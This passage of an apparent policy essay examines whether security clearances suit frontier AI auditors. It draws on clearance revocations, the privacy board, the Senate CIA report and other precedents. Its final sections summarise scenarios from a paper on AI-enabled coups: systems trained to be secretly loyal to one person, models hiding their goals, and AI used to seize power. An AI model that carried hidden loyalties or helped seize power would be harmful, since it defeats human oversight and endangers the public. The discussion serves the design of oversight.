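It is unclear whether Krebs had a clearance. He did not answer when asked, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* (2025). SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business, but its shares fell 7 percent the next day, more than those of similar companies. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne within a week and insisted the decision was "mine alone", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Krebs Exits SentinelOne After Security Clearance Pulled*. It was unclear at the time whether he would sue.

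Universities are exposed in the same way. In a second order that day, Trump targeted Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who had become a lecturer at the University of Pennsylvania. That order covered clearances held by people at the university, according to Axios' *Trump orders investigations into 2 DHS officials from his first term* (2025). A university AI laboratory with a few cleared researchers could therefore suffer because of a critic in another department.

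### How a few cases could silence many

Withdrawing clearances puts pressure on employers as well as individual critics. Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025) explains that companies need cleared staff to bid for certain government contracts, and lawyers need clearances to take certain cases. When the government also suspends the clearances of a critic's colleagues, the critic has to consider the colleagues' jobs, and managers have a reason to avoid hiring critics.

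The risk of losing clearances can discourage criticism even if nobody issues a threat. A hypothetical audit firm earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from classified contracts. Its staff discover that a government-endorsed testing method does not work. If the partners think publishing this carries a 5 percent chance of losing the classified work, the expected cost is $300,000 a year. If they leave the finding out, readers won't know it existed. The partners might have put the chance of losing the work near zero before the SentinelOne case, but reading about it would be enough to raise their estimate.

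The expected cost would be $25,000 if $500,000 of the firm's income depended on clearances, and $500,000 if all of it did. A rule requiring clearances for every frontier AI audit would make every firm depend on them for all of its income, including firms that have never worked for the government.

The best evidence of the effect comes from Reuters, which asked 33 of the largest American cybersecurity firms and three industry groups about the action against SentinelOne. Eleven companies declined to comment, and 24 other firms and groups did not respond or did not answer the question. Only the Cyber Threat Alliance, a trade group, commented, and its president accused the White House of using the government as a weapon. An executive who would not give his name asked what officials would do to people like him if they were willing to crush Krebs.

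This was a journalist's count over a couple of days, not a study of behaviour. Companies often refuse to discuss a competitor's troubles, and Reuters had no less heated dispute to compare this one with. Trump had also ordered an investigation of Krebs, so fear of prosecutors may explain part of the silence. Contributors to Lawfare gave a more ordinary explanation, that most of these firms had more to lose than to gain by speaking.

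Within a week, lawmakers and former officials had started defending Krebs, according to Axios' *Cyber community slowly rallies around Krebs* (2025). Some people who work in elections dismissed the order as political theatre, while others hired lawyers and cleaned up their social media accounts, Votebeat (2025) reported.

The evidence among lawyers is also mixed. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) cites David Lat's reporting that big law firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration as evidence of a chilling effect. Yet four targeted firms sued and won, and Zaid fought his own case while turning away clients whose work required a clearance. Lawyers also have professional duties to clients and ready access to the courts, whereas a small AI nonprofit would have neither the money for a long lawsuit nor a client whose rights it could invoke.

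None of this evidence measures whether cleared auditors write milder reports, the question that matters most for AI oversight. Researchers could test that by giving cleared and uncleared auditors the same material about a model and comparing what they write about the developer and the government.

### Pressure on the people who run the system

Officials can also use their control over clearances to help their allies. Tricia Newbold, who had worked in the Executive Office of the President for 18 years under both parties, told congressional investigators in 2019 that senior officials had overruled 25 clearance denials. The concerns in those cases included foreign influence, conflicts of interest, drug use and criminal conduct. Her account is in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Summary of Interview with White House Whistleblower on Security Clearances* (2019). The committee's Democratic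 majority staff wrote the summary after an interview that staff from both parties attended.

Newbold accepted that the president could overrule her, but she complained that officials were overruling her without recording why the risk was acceptable. In one case, she and a colleague had recommended denial because of foreign influence, outside activities and personal conduct. Her manager approved the clearance and noted that the activities had taken place before the person joined the government. In another case, he asked her to change her recommendation and she refused. That denial stood, and the person later left the White House.

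In January 2019 the White House suspended her for 14 days without pay, saying she had not followed a new policy on scanning documents into separate files. Her superiors also accused her of defying authority. She considered the suspension retaliation. After she returned, her superiors took away her role in reviewing other adjudicators' decisions. Committee staff wrote that other whistleblowers had supported her account but were too afraid for their careers to do so publicly.

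If her account is right, an official could fill a panel of cleared AI evaluators with political allies who had failed the ordinary review. Clearance statistics would count them with all other approvals. Congress could do little about it, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Who Gets Access?*, because presidents claim control over secrets under the Constitution and the Supreme Court largely supported that view in *Egan*.

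A dispute at CISA in 2025 and 2026 shows that officials can lose access for enforcing a security rule. In July 2025 the agency's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, sought access to a restricted intelligence programme and took a polygraph, which he reportedly failed. On 1 August the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) suspended the clearances of at least five career staff and a contractor who had helped arrange the test, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) to two inspectors general. Three days later they were on administrative leave. DHS accused them of misleading Gottumukkala about whether he needed the test.

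The Steady State, a group of former officials, replied in its *Steady State Letter To House Committee* (2025) that the agency that owns such a programme decides who needs a polygraph, and the staff were only carrying out its rules. It added that a polygraph has no formal "fail". An examiner may report signs of deception, no such signs, or no opinion, and officials may not punish anyone on that result alone. The public does not know which result Gottumukkala received, so the dispute does not prove that he was a security risk.

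DHS had a newly created internal unit, instead of its inspector general, investigate the staff. Their clearances were still suspended in February 2026, when the department moved Gottumukkala to another job. DHS dropped the investigation in March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam* (2026). Nextgov/FCW could not establish whether all the staff would return. They had spent more than six months away from work without a final decision against them.

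The Steady State, a group of former officials, also had to submit its letter to the executive branch for prepublication review before sending it to Congress, even though the letter asked Congress to investigate the executive branch. Reviewers approved it on condition that the group add a disclaimer if it published the letter more widely.

### The SECURE Act

Since 1994, federal law has called for minimum standards so that "employees in the executive branch of Government" learn why an agency is denying or ending their access to classified information and get a chance to respond. The *SECURE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which Representative Min introduced in June 2025 to strengthen these procedures, would replace the quoted phrase with "individuals".

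The change would cover a private auditor, a university scientist or a lawyer like Zaid. Many contractors already get similar protection under Executive Order 12968, but a president can rewrite an executive order, unlike a statute, without Congress. The bill would also require a yearly report on the number of people whose clearances agencies had refused or revoked at each level, with each person's employer, the reasons and the result of any appeal. Congress could then see whether the people losing access came disproportionately from, say, universities or AI nonprofits.

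The bill would keep the national security exception to these procedures. Presidents might also resist the bill. George W. Bush objected in 2004 to parts of a law that he believed regulated access to secrets, and Trump claimed in 2017 that his authority over classified information did not depend on Congress.

In *Lee*, the D.C. Circuit left open the possibility that Congress could give judges a standard to apply by restricting officials' discretion. The SECURE Act sets no such standard. An auditor who lost her clearance after criticising the government would learn the official reason and could respond, but the agency would still decide whether her response was good enough.

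## How cleared overseers have performed outside AI

For decades, governments have cleared outsiders to examine spy agencies, weapons programmes and secret evidence, and some of those overseers have published findings that embarrassed the officials who gave them access. The harshest reports came from people whose jobs did not depend on the agency they examined and who had a powerful backer outside it. Overseers did less well where a president or prime minister controlled who served or what they could publish.

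### The privacy board and the NSA's phone records

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all the calls that certain American phone companies handled. The records covered who phoned whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Thirteen senators from both parties asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency, to investigate and write a public report.

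The president nominates the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and the Senate confirms them for staggered six-year terms. By law, no more than three may belong to the same party. Executive agencies handle their clearances. In 2013 the members included a retired appeals judge, two lawyers from George W. Bush's Justice Department, and James Dempsey, who had spent years at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The clearance process evidently did not exclude Dempsey, a professional critic of surveillance, although he also had a president's nomination.

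The Board's chairman, David Medine, told Congress that members had received classified briefings from the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and others, watched a demonstration of the phone programme and read secret court opinions (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). They also held public sessions with academics, former judges and campaigners.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's telephone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The Board also concluded that the programme was illegal, because the law let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting them in bulk before they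 had any connection to one. EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) reported that members agreed unanimously that the programme had not proved useful in finding unknown terrorists, but only a majority thought it illegal.

The Board published its report in January 2014, about seven months after the senators' request. It let intelligence agencies check the facts in its passages on effectiveness, but did not show them its conclusions at that stage. The White House saw a near-final draft three weeks before publication. Medine testified that the classification review changed nothing in the analysis or recommendations, and that nobody outside the Board reviewed the substance.

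The Board could not make anyone act on its advice. A year later, the digital rights group EFF pointed out that the Board's first recommendation, to end the programme, had still not been implemented. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) gives the Board some of the credit. An appeals court had also ruled against the programme in May 2015, and none of this would have happened without the leak.

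Judges of a secret court had approved the programme since 2006, and members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about it, yet the public learned of it only through an illegal leak. The Board can hardly be blamed for this, since Medine took office five days before the first news story. But its report is much stronger evidence that cleared overseers will speak plainly about a programme already under public debate than that they would expose one the public didn't know about.

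### How presidents weakened the Board

The Board's history is a rough experiment, because its members have held clearances under two arrangements. Congress created the Board in 2004 inside the president's office, and the president could dismiss members at will. White House officials made more than 200 changes to its first report to Congress. Lanny Davis, the Board's only Democrat, resigned in protest in 2007. Congress then rebuilt the Board as an independent agency with fixed terms, and that Board wrote the phone records report.

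Fixed terms did not keep the Board's seats filled. By March 2017 it had one member left and could not conduct business until the president nominated more and the Senate confirmed them. The Board had planned to publish a report on surveillance under Executive Order 12333 by the end of 2016, but it did not publish a general report on the subject until 2021. A president who dislikes an overseer can leave seats empty, which attracts far less attention than revoking someone's clearance.

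In January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democrats. One of them, Travis LeBlanc, could have stayed until 2028, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Another, Edward Felten, is a computer scientist with the kind of technical knowledge an AI auditor would need. The only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in Trump's first administration, which left the Board two members short of a quorum. Trump revoked the clearances of Zaid and Krebs, but he didn't need to do that to remove the Board members.

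LeBlanc and Felten sued. The law creating the Board does not expressly stop a president from firing its members, but a district judge ruled in May 2025 that Congress had implied this limit by designing a nonpartisan body of experts. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 1 July. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the court expected the government to win because the president can generally fire senior officials unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The full court declined to reconsider the suspension, MLex reported in *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025).

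Their prospects have since worsened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The Board's case was still before the appeals court in November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued for the members on behalf of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Under the ruling, Congress also could no longer count on fixed terms to protect members of a new AI oversight board in the executive branch from being fired, whatever clearance rules it set.

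#### What one remaining member produced

In 2023, when Democrats had a majority, the Board recommended requiring a judge's approval for FBI searches for Americans in data collected under Section 702, a law that lets agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Williams dissented. In April 2026, shortly before Congress was due to decide whether to renew the law, the Board's staff issued a report that praised the law and warned that too few searches for Americans could leave threats undetected. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes civil liberties groups who refused to treat the staff report as a real Board report. A spokesperson replied that the full Board had adopted rules for such reports in October 2024.

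The groups had fought Section 702 for years and would have disliked a favourable report from anybody. The full Board had found the programme valuable and largely lawful in July 2014, six months after condemning the phone records programme. Still, the shift between 2023 and 2026 came after the membership changed, not after any new rule about clearances.

The shrunken Board has still criticised a powerful agency, though more for poor management than for abuse of power. PCLOB's *Events and Press* summarises another staff report, on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats. The report credits the bureau's effort but finds that the process lacks rigour and clarity and has little influence on where resources go.

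### The Senate report on CIA detention

The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff carried out the most damaging investigation of a government agency by cleared overseers in recent American history. In 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the CIA's secret detention of terrorism suspects after the September 11 attacks. Its staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records. The committee approved a report of about 6,700 pages in December 2012 and published a summary of roughly 500 pages two years later.

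The staff found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, 26 of them wrongfully, and had treated prisoners more brutally than it told policymakers. They concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get information, and that the agency had repeatedly misled the White House, Congress and the public about the results. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but disputed that its methods had produced nothing useful. Republican members, whose staff had withdrawn early, objected that the investigators had not interviewed the officers involved.

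Committee staff need clearances, but under the Senate's rules the committee itself decides who gets them, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. It also hires and fires the staff. A CIA officer who resented the investigation would therefore have had to persuade senators to end it. He could not have ended it by telling a sympathetic security office that he doubted an investigator's loyalty.

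#### The fight over access and release

The CIA also resisted by insisting that the staff work in a building it had leased, on computers it supplied. In 2010 agency personnel removed more than 900 documents or pages that the staff had already been able to read. The White House held back about 9,400 more while it considered whether to claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications from Congress.

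In early 2014 the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, accused the CIA of searching the staff's side of the computer system. The agency had been trying to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported many of their findings. A CIA lawyer had already referred the staff to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The department declined to pursue either the staff or the CIA. The CIA's inspector general then found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and the CIA's director apologised.

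Release took another eight months of argument. The committee voted in April 2014 to send the summary for declassification, and the White House let the CIA lead the review. The first version came back with about 15 percent of the text blacked out, including pseudonyms the staff had used to help readers tell officers apart. Feinstein refused to publish that version, and the final one had about 7 percent blacked out.

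She had some bargaining power, because Senate rules let the committee begin a process for disclosing secrets over a president's objection. Senator Mark Udall, who had just lost his seat, had also hinted that he might read the findings aloud in the chamber, where the Constitution would have protected him from prosecution. Few auditors will have such an ally. Despite her bargaining power, the full report remains classified. When Republicans took control of the Senate in 2015, the new committee chairman asked the executive branch to return its copies.

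### Access that comes with an elected office

Udall could make that threat because he did not need a security clearance. Members of Congress can see secrets because they were elected, and no one interviews their neighbours or weighs their debts and foreign friends first. Officials cannot remove a senator from office by finding "questionable judgment" under Guideline E. Members still depend on agencies to brief them, though, and for some covert operations the president may inform only eight congressional leaders.

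Members of Congress have seldom disclosed secrets in the chamber, even though the Constitution protects what they say there. Senator Ron Wyden sat on the Intelligence Committee and knew about the phone records programme. In 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the law, but he did not say what the interpretation was. Snowden's documents revealed it two years later. Wyden faced no realistic risk of prosecution, but the Senate can discipline members who reveal secrets, and colleagues and agencies might have stopped trusting him.

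This is the best evidence that secrecy can quiet an overseer whom no security office approved. It also suggests that replacing clearances with another form of access would not by itself make auditors candid. Such access has a practical drawback too, because a senator may be entitled to read a classified test of an AI model but will probably need a specialist with a clearance to explain it.

### The physicists and directed-energy weapons

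The closest precedent for AI auditing may be a 1980s study in which outside scientists assessed a technology they could not fully examine without access to secret information. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was spending heavily on lasers and particle beams meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The American Physical Society commissioned its own assessment, led by Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Harvard physicist with a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories.

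The society chose the panel, whose members came from universities, companies and military laboratories. The members held clearances, and the Defense Department arranged classified briefings. The panel concluded that even in the best circumstances, finding out whether such weapons would work and survive an attack would take a decade or more of intensive research. One leading type of chemical laser needed to become at least 100 times more powerful.

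The panel finished its report in the autumn of 1986, but classification review delayed publication by about seven months, until April 1987. The office that ran the programme called the conclusions too pessimistic, but it could not easily dismiss the panel as uninformed or hostile, because the members had seen the secret data and several worked in the military's own laboratories. Clearance gave these academics' criticism more authority, because officials could not claim that the panel would think differently if it knew what they knew.

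The delay did limited harm because physicists' knowledge of lasers changes little in seven months. An AI auditor's findings go out of date much faster, so the same wait could make the work worthless.

### Theodore Postol and the missile test

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked at the Pentagon, challenged a later missile defence programme without the backing of a professional society. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that data from a 1997 flight test showed that the interceptor's sensor could not reliably tell a warhead from a decoy balloon, and that the people responsible had hidden this. He relied on documents from a lawsuit by a contractor's former employee and believed they contained no secrets.

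The Pentagon then classified his letter. Three security agents came to his office and offered to show him a secret document. He refused to read it because he suspected that doing so would bind him to secrecy on the subject. A clearance can work against a critic because someone who has worked out a fact from open sources may find it harder to repeat after an official has shown him the same fact in a classified file.

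Postol also accused MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the military, of covering up the sensor's failure in a review it had helped write. MIT decided the accusation deserved a full investigation, but for years the Pentagon refused to let the university's investigators see the classified material. In 2006 it accepted an inquiry by two people, one of them a former head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. They found no misconduct. Postol had objected that the former executive had a conflict of interest.

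He may have been wrong about the cover-up, but readers outside the government cannot tell because they have never seen all the data. His job was secure and he published freely for many years, but he had no one with the power to open the files to a scientist whom both sides trusted.

### Canada's committee of parliamentarians

In 2017, Canada created the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, an oversight body with up to 11 members from both houses of Parliament. The cabinet appoints members on the prime minister's recommendation, after he consults the other party leaders, and can remove them. Members need a Top Secret clearance and must keep what they learn secret for life. Unlike American senators, they cannot rely on parliamentary privilege if the government prosecutes them for revealing it.

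Ministers may refuse to give the committee some information. The committee sends each report to the prime minister, who can order the removal of passages that would harm national security or foreign relations before Parliament sees it. Judged by these rules alone, the committee is close to a pool of state-aligned overseers.

Yet in June 2024 the committee reported that some members of Parliament had knowingly or half-knowingly helped foreign states interfere in Canadian politics, and that the government had been slow to respond. The published version did not name the members, but the report dominated Canadian politics for weeks. In January 2025 a judge who led a public inquiry into foreign interference found no evidence of traitors in Parliament, and thought the committee had stated some findings more firmly than the intelligence justified. If she was right, the cleared committee had been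 too alarmist rather than too deferential to the government. Without the inquiry, which had its own access to the classified intelligence, nobody outside the committee could have corrected it.

Pierre Poilievre, the leader of the opposition, declined to obtain the clearance he needed to read the full report, saying it would prevent him from speaking freely and holding the government to account. The leaders of other parties accepted theirs, and opponents accused Poilievre of avoiding inconvenient facts. A count of refused applications would not include him, because he chose not to seek clearance.

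### Special advocates in British courts

Britain uses special advocates when a court must consider evidence that the government will not show the other side, such as intelligence in a deportation case. The government's law officers appoint these advocates from a list of barristers who have passed Developed Vetting. An advocate represents the excluded person's interests in the closed part of the case but is not that person's lawyer in the usual sense.

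Before reading the secret evidence, the advocate can talk to the client as any barrister would. Afterwards the client can still send written messages, but the advocate needs the court's permission to reply or ask questions, and the government can object. Suppose the secret file places a man at a meeting in Leeds on a certain day. He might have a train ticket to Cornwall for that day, but the advocate cannot ask where he was without revealing what the file contains.

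In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reduced the problem by ruling that a person facing severe restrictions on their liberty must be told enough of the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

Some special advocates have been effective within these limits. In 2006 the government had to explain why its secret evidence about a false passport in one terrorism case contradicted its evidence in another. The contradiction was discovered because the same advocate happened to work on both cases. Nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed because different advocates handled the cases.

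Special advocates, as a group, have been outspoken about the system that employs them. One of the most senior, Ian Macdonald, resigned in 2004 over the indefinite detention of foreign suspects. When ministers proposed extending secret hearings to ordinary civil cases in 2011, most of the serving advocates signed a response calling them inherently unfair, but Parliament approved the extension. The advocates could publicly describe the unfairness in general terms, but could not give examples from closed court.

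### The cases side by side

| Overseers | Who chose them | Who cleared them | What they found | What they could publish | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy board, 2014 | The president, with the Senate's consent | Executive agencies | Phone records programme illegal and of little use | Their own report, after classification review | Stayed in office; Congress ended the programme in 2015 |
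| US privacy board, since 2025 | The president, who removed three of the four members | Executive agencies | Section 702 valuable; an FBI process lacks rigour | Staff reports, without a quorum | Two removed members are still in court |
| Senate committee staff | The committee | The committee, consulting the Director of National Intelligence | CIA brutality and false claims of success | A summary; the full report is still secret | The CIA searched their files and sought a prosecution |
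| Members of Congress | Voters | Nobody | Wyden knew how officials were reading the law | Speeches in the chamber, at the risk of discipline by colleagues | Wyden is still a senator |
| Physicists' panel, 1987 | The American Physical Society | Federal agencies | A decade or more of research needed | Their report, after about seven months' review | Officials disputed the findings |
| Canadian committee | The prime minister, after consulting other parties | The Canadian government | Some parliamentarians helped foreign states | A version edited on the prime minister's orders | A judge later questioned some findings |
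| UK special advocates | The government's law officers | The UK government | Errors in secret evidence | Almost nothing from closed cases | One resigned in protest; others still serve |

### Tenure, publication and a backer outside the executive

Almost every row includes a government clearance, so clearance alone cannot explain why some overseers achieved so much more than others. Job security explains part of the difference. The physicists' careers did not depend on the missile programme, and the privacy board was boldest when members expected to serve out their terms. But Postol had a secure job and still could not settle his dispute, while the Senate staff could have lost their jobs at any time if the senators had turned against them.

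Publication mattered more. The privacy board and the physicists could expect to publish a full argument once reviewers had removed the secrets. Special advocates can win a case without the public learning anything from it. The Canadian committee has a weaker right to publish than the privacy board had in 2014, yet its edited report still started a national argument, so partial publication can be valuable.

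The Senate staff had the most powerful backer, Senator Feinstein, and survived the most hostile treatment. She could hold up business, question officials in public and refuse a heavily redacted text. A professional society backed the physicists on a smaller scale, by making the project its own so that no official could cancel it. Postol's university pressed for access, but it also ran the laboratory he was accusing, which depended on Pentagon funds.

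There are only a handful of cases, and the three advantages often occurred together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The Canadian committee had a weak version of all three and still caused an uproar. Individual character presumably matters too, since a timid panel could have written a timid report even with every protection.

### Why failures of secret oversight are hard to count

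The well-known cases of cleared oversight are badly skewed towards success, because they became well known only when somebody published the findings. If a cleared panel found a serious fault and agreed to leave it out, its report would look like that of a panel that had found nothing wrong. If cleared overseers found serious faults in 100 secret programmes and disclosed those in five, outsiders could not tell whether the true total was five or 100.

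Some failures surface by accident, as the British passport error and the phone records programme did. These cases show that silence doesn't prove good behaviour, but they are not enough to estimate how often failures occur. Some successes are hidden too, such as when an overseer privately persuades an agency to stop something harmful. As old committee papers are declassified, historians could learn more by comparing what members knew with what they told the public at the time.

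### How AI auditing differs

Most of these overseers were judging the government that had cleared them. An AI auditor would usually be judging a company, and officials would have less reason to punish a harsh report about a developer than one about themselves. The precedents are most relevant when criticism of a company also reflects on the government, as when an auditor finds fault with a model that the military uses or a test that the NSA designed. An auditor also has to worry about whether the developer will hire it again, whereas the Senate staff did not depend on the CIA for future work.

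Outsiders could check the work of cleared AI auditors more easily than that of the NSA's overseers. Anyone can question a public model, whereas nobody outside the NSA could query its phone records database. An uncleared researcher who gets a dangerous answer from a public model can challenge a cleared auditor's finding that it is safe. This check does not work for unreleased models, and it cannot reveal what a company knew or when.

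The Senate study took more than five years, and the privacy board needed seven months with full cooperation from the agencies. A report due every six months under the FRONTIER Act would not leave enough time for either. A developer or an official could blunt a finding without censoring it by arguing about a redaction until the next model came out.

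## What kind of trustworthiness an auditor needs

People can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another. An engineer who would never leak a secret may lack the knowledge to find a fault or the courage to report it. An AI auditor needs to keep secrets, avoid tampering with the model, understand the technology, be independent of both the developer and the state, and be willing to report bad news. Clearance investigators closely examine whether someone will keep secrets and, to some extent, the risk of sabotage. They don't test the other qualities, and the clearance system may weaken some of them.

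### What a clearance tests and what it misses

Most of the adjudicative guidelines are ways of guessing whether a person will give away secrets, although how well vetting predicts betrayal is uncertain. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to keep secrets, but they rely on nondisclosure agreements, liability for breaches, professional penalties, and monitored devices or supervised work at the company. Those measures also restrain people who are loyal but careless.

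An auditor with permission to retrain a model could plant a hidden behaviour in it. The guidelines cover sabotage and foreign influence, so an investigation might catch a foreign agent, but it is much less likely to catch someone who would alter a model as a favour to the developer's chief executive or a senior American official. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends a check that works whatever the culprit's motive. The developer would record a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and keep copies in several safe places, so that any later change would show.

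Clearance investigators do not test technical competence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their analysts, by slipping trial cases into their ordinary work. It also notes that no institution yet certifies AI evaluators. A cautious official might therefore treat a clearance as a sign of quality because it is easy to check.

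Requiring clearances can also make the whole pool of auditors less competent. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), most American AI security experts work outside government, and existing hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring them in fast enough for a crisis.

Clearance investigators give little attention to whether an auditor is independent of the developer, because the guideline on finances is mainly about debts that might tempt someone to sell secrets, not about shares in an AI company.

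Independence from the state is more complicated, because the clearance standard requires loyalty to the United States, not obedience to the officials in power. A loyal auditor might be the first to object if a president misused an AI model. But none of the 13 guidelines covers whether an applicant would stand up to a superior, and the government can withdraw the clearance of someone who does.

Willingness to report bad news can even count against an applicant, because the guidelines contain no mitigating condition for a deliberate leak in the public interest. Officials can reply that an auditor should report through authorised channels instead, which is a good answer as long as the people who control those channels are willing to hear bad news.

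Developers can silence people too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit, and they recommend legal protection for good-faith audits. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

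### The independence conditions in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues set out detailed conditions for an auditor's independence, nearly all of them about money and jobs. Individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the company they assess. But many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies, so excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Their compromise bars lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company and requires other team members to disclose their holdings.

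An audit firm should also avoid depending on any one client for a material share of its revenue. In other fields the limit is often 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect it may have to be higher for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Firms should keep auditing separate from consulting. People who move between developers and audit firms, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period.

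An auditor's pay must not depend on what the audit finds. Even then, an auditor may soften a report in the hope of being hired again, so Brundage and colleagues want research into ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the audited company. They called for progress by the end of 2026.

The conditions do little to protect auditors' independence from government. Auditors should be free from "commercial or political influence", but the specific safeguards for auditors all deal with commercial ties. The list of possible auditors includes government bodies. The revenue limit might help if a government agency counts as a client, but a firm that got 12 percent of its income from each of eight agencies would meet the limit while depending on the government for 96 percent.

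Brundage and colleagues address capture by a government only for the body that would set standards for auditors and discipline them. That body would have several sources of funding, and several governments could endorse its standards and appoint or remove its board members. This would make it hard for one hostile government to strip an auditor of accreditation. But that government could still revoke the auditor's security clearance, and the accreditation would then be of little use for any audit that required clearance.

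Legislators have taken a similarly narrow view. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. The FRONTIER Act's independence test also covers ties to the industry but not to the government.

Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluation organisations, also want safeguards against political and ideological conflicts, but they admit that more research is needed on how to detect these. An auditor can list shareholdings in a public register, but there is no equally simple way to record whether an auditor wants to please the White House.

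### Three dangers that call for different qualities

The right balance of qualities depends on what the auditor is supposed to prevent. That could be a foreign state stealing a model, a developer hiding a risk, the developer's leaders misusing the system, or officials misusing it with the developer's help.

| Quality | Effect of a clearance | Foreign state steals the model | Developer hides a risk or its leaders misuse the system | Officials misuse the system with the developer's help |
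|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets | Tests it | Essential | Helps an auditor get deep access | Could help the officials if the misuse is itself secret |
| Not tampering | Partly tests it | Essential if the auditor can alter the model | Essential, so that the auditor does not destroy evidence for the company | Essential, so that the auditor does not help the plotters |
| Technical competence | Ignores it and may shrink the pool | Needed to judge the company's defences | Essential | Essential |
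| Independence from the developer | Mostly ignores it | Needed to report weak defences honestly | Essential | Essential, because the developer is helping |
| Independence from the state | May weaken it | Less important | Matters if officials protect the company | Essential |
| Willingness to report bad news | May weaken it | Needed if defences are weak | Essential | Essential |

Clearance mainly addresses theft. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), RAND found that without the government's help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights. The government could warn companies about hackers and help them protect their data centres. Clearing auditors would deal only with thefts that involve an auditor.

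An auditor checking a dishonest developer has to find evidence that skilled people want to hide. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and starts using it to gain power. Everyone involved could hold a clearance, because the plan doesn't require the foreign contacts or unpaid debts that clearance investigations look for.

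A skilled and independent auditor may still need deep access. In an experiment that Forethought cites, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Every team with access to the training data succeeded, but the team that could only question the model failed. If a developer opens its training data to an auditor because the auditor has a clearance, the clearance could therefore help expose the developer's own misconduct.

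### What the paper on AI-enabled coups recommends

Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers to obey and civil servants to carry out orders, so enough refusals can stop a coup. It argues that very capable AI could remove that protection in several ways. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to one person and then have it help build the next system, which would inherit the loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it for cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy.

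In one invented scenario, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development into a new agency. He uses its models to plan election campaigns, watch the public and selectively prosecute opponents. The models then carry out a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, which gives him an excuse for emergency rule. In another scenario, military plotters include the few officers with clearances for the most advanced cyber tools. Their clearances give them the tools to attempt a coup instead of preventing one.

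These are thought experiments. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing in April 2025, stressed that the risks depended on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. Armies or governments would also have to be using obedient and secretly loyal systems. Researchers had already built models that hid their goals until they could act on them, but nobody had used one in a coup.

For oversight, the paper recommends giving power and information to many institutions. Both the executive and the legislature should have technical experts. Where companies can't safely publish information about their models, they should share it with many employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties, government AI institutes and independent auditors. Where possible, they should also share it with academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists. If a company withholds a powerful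 political strategy system from the public, trusted outsiders should have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives, or at least be able to monitor how those people use it.

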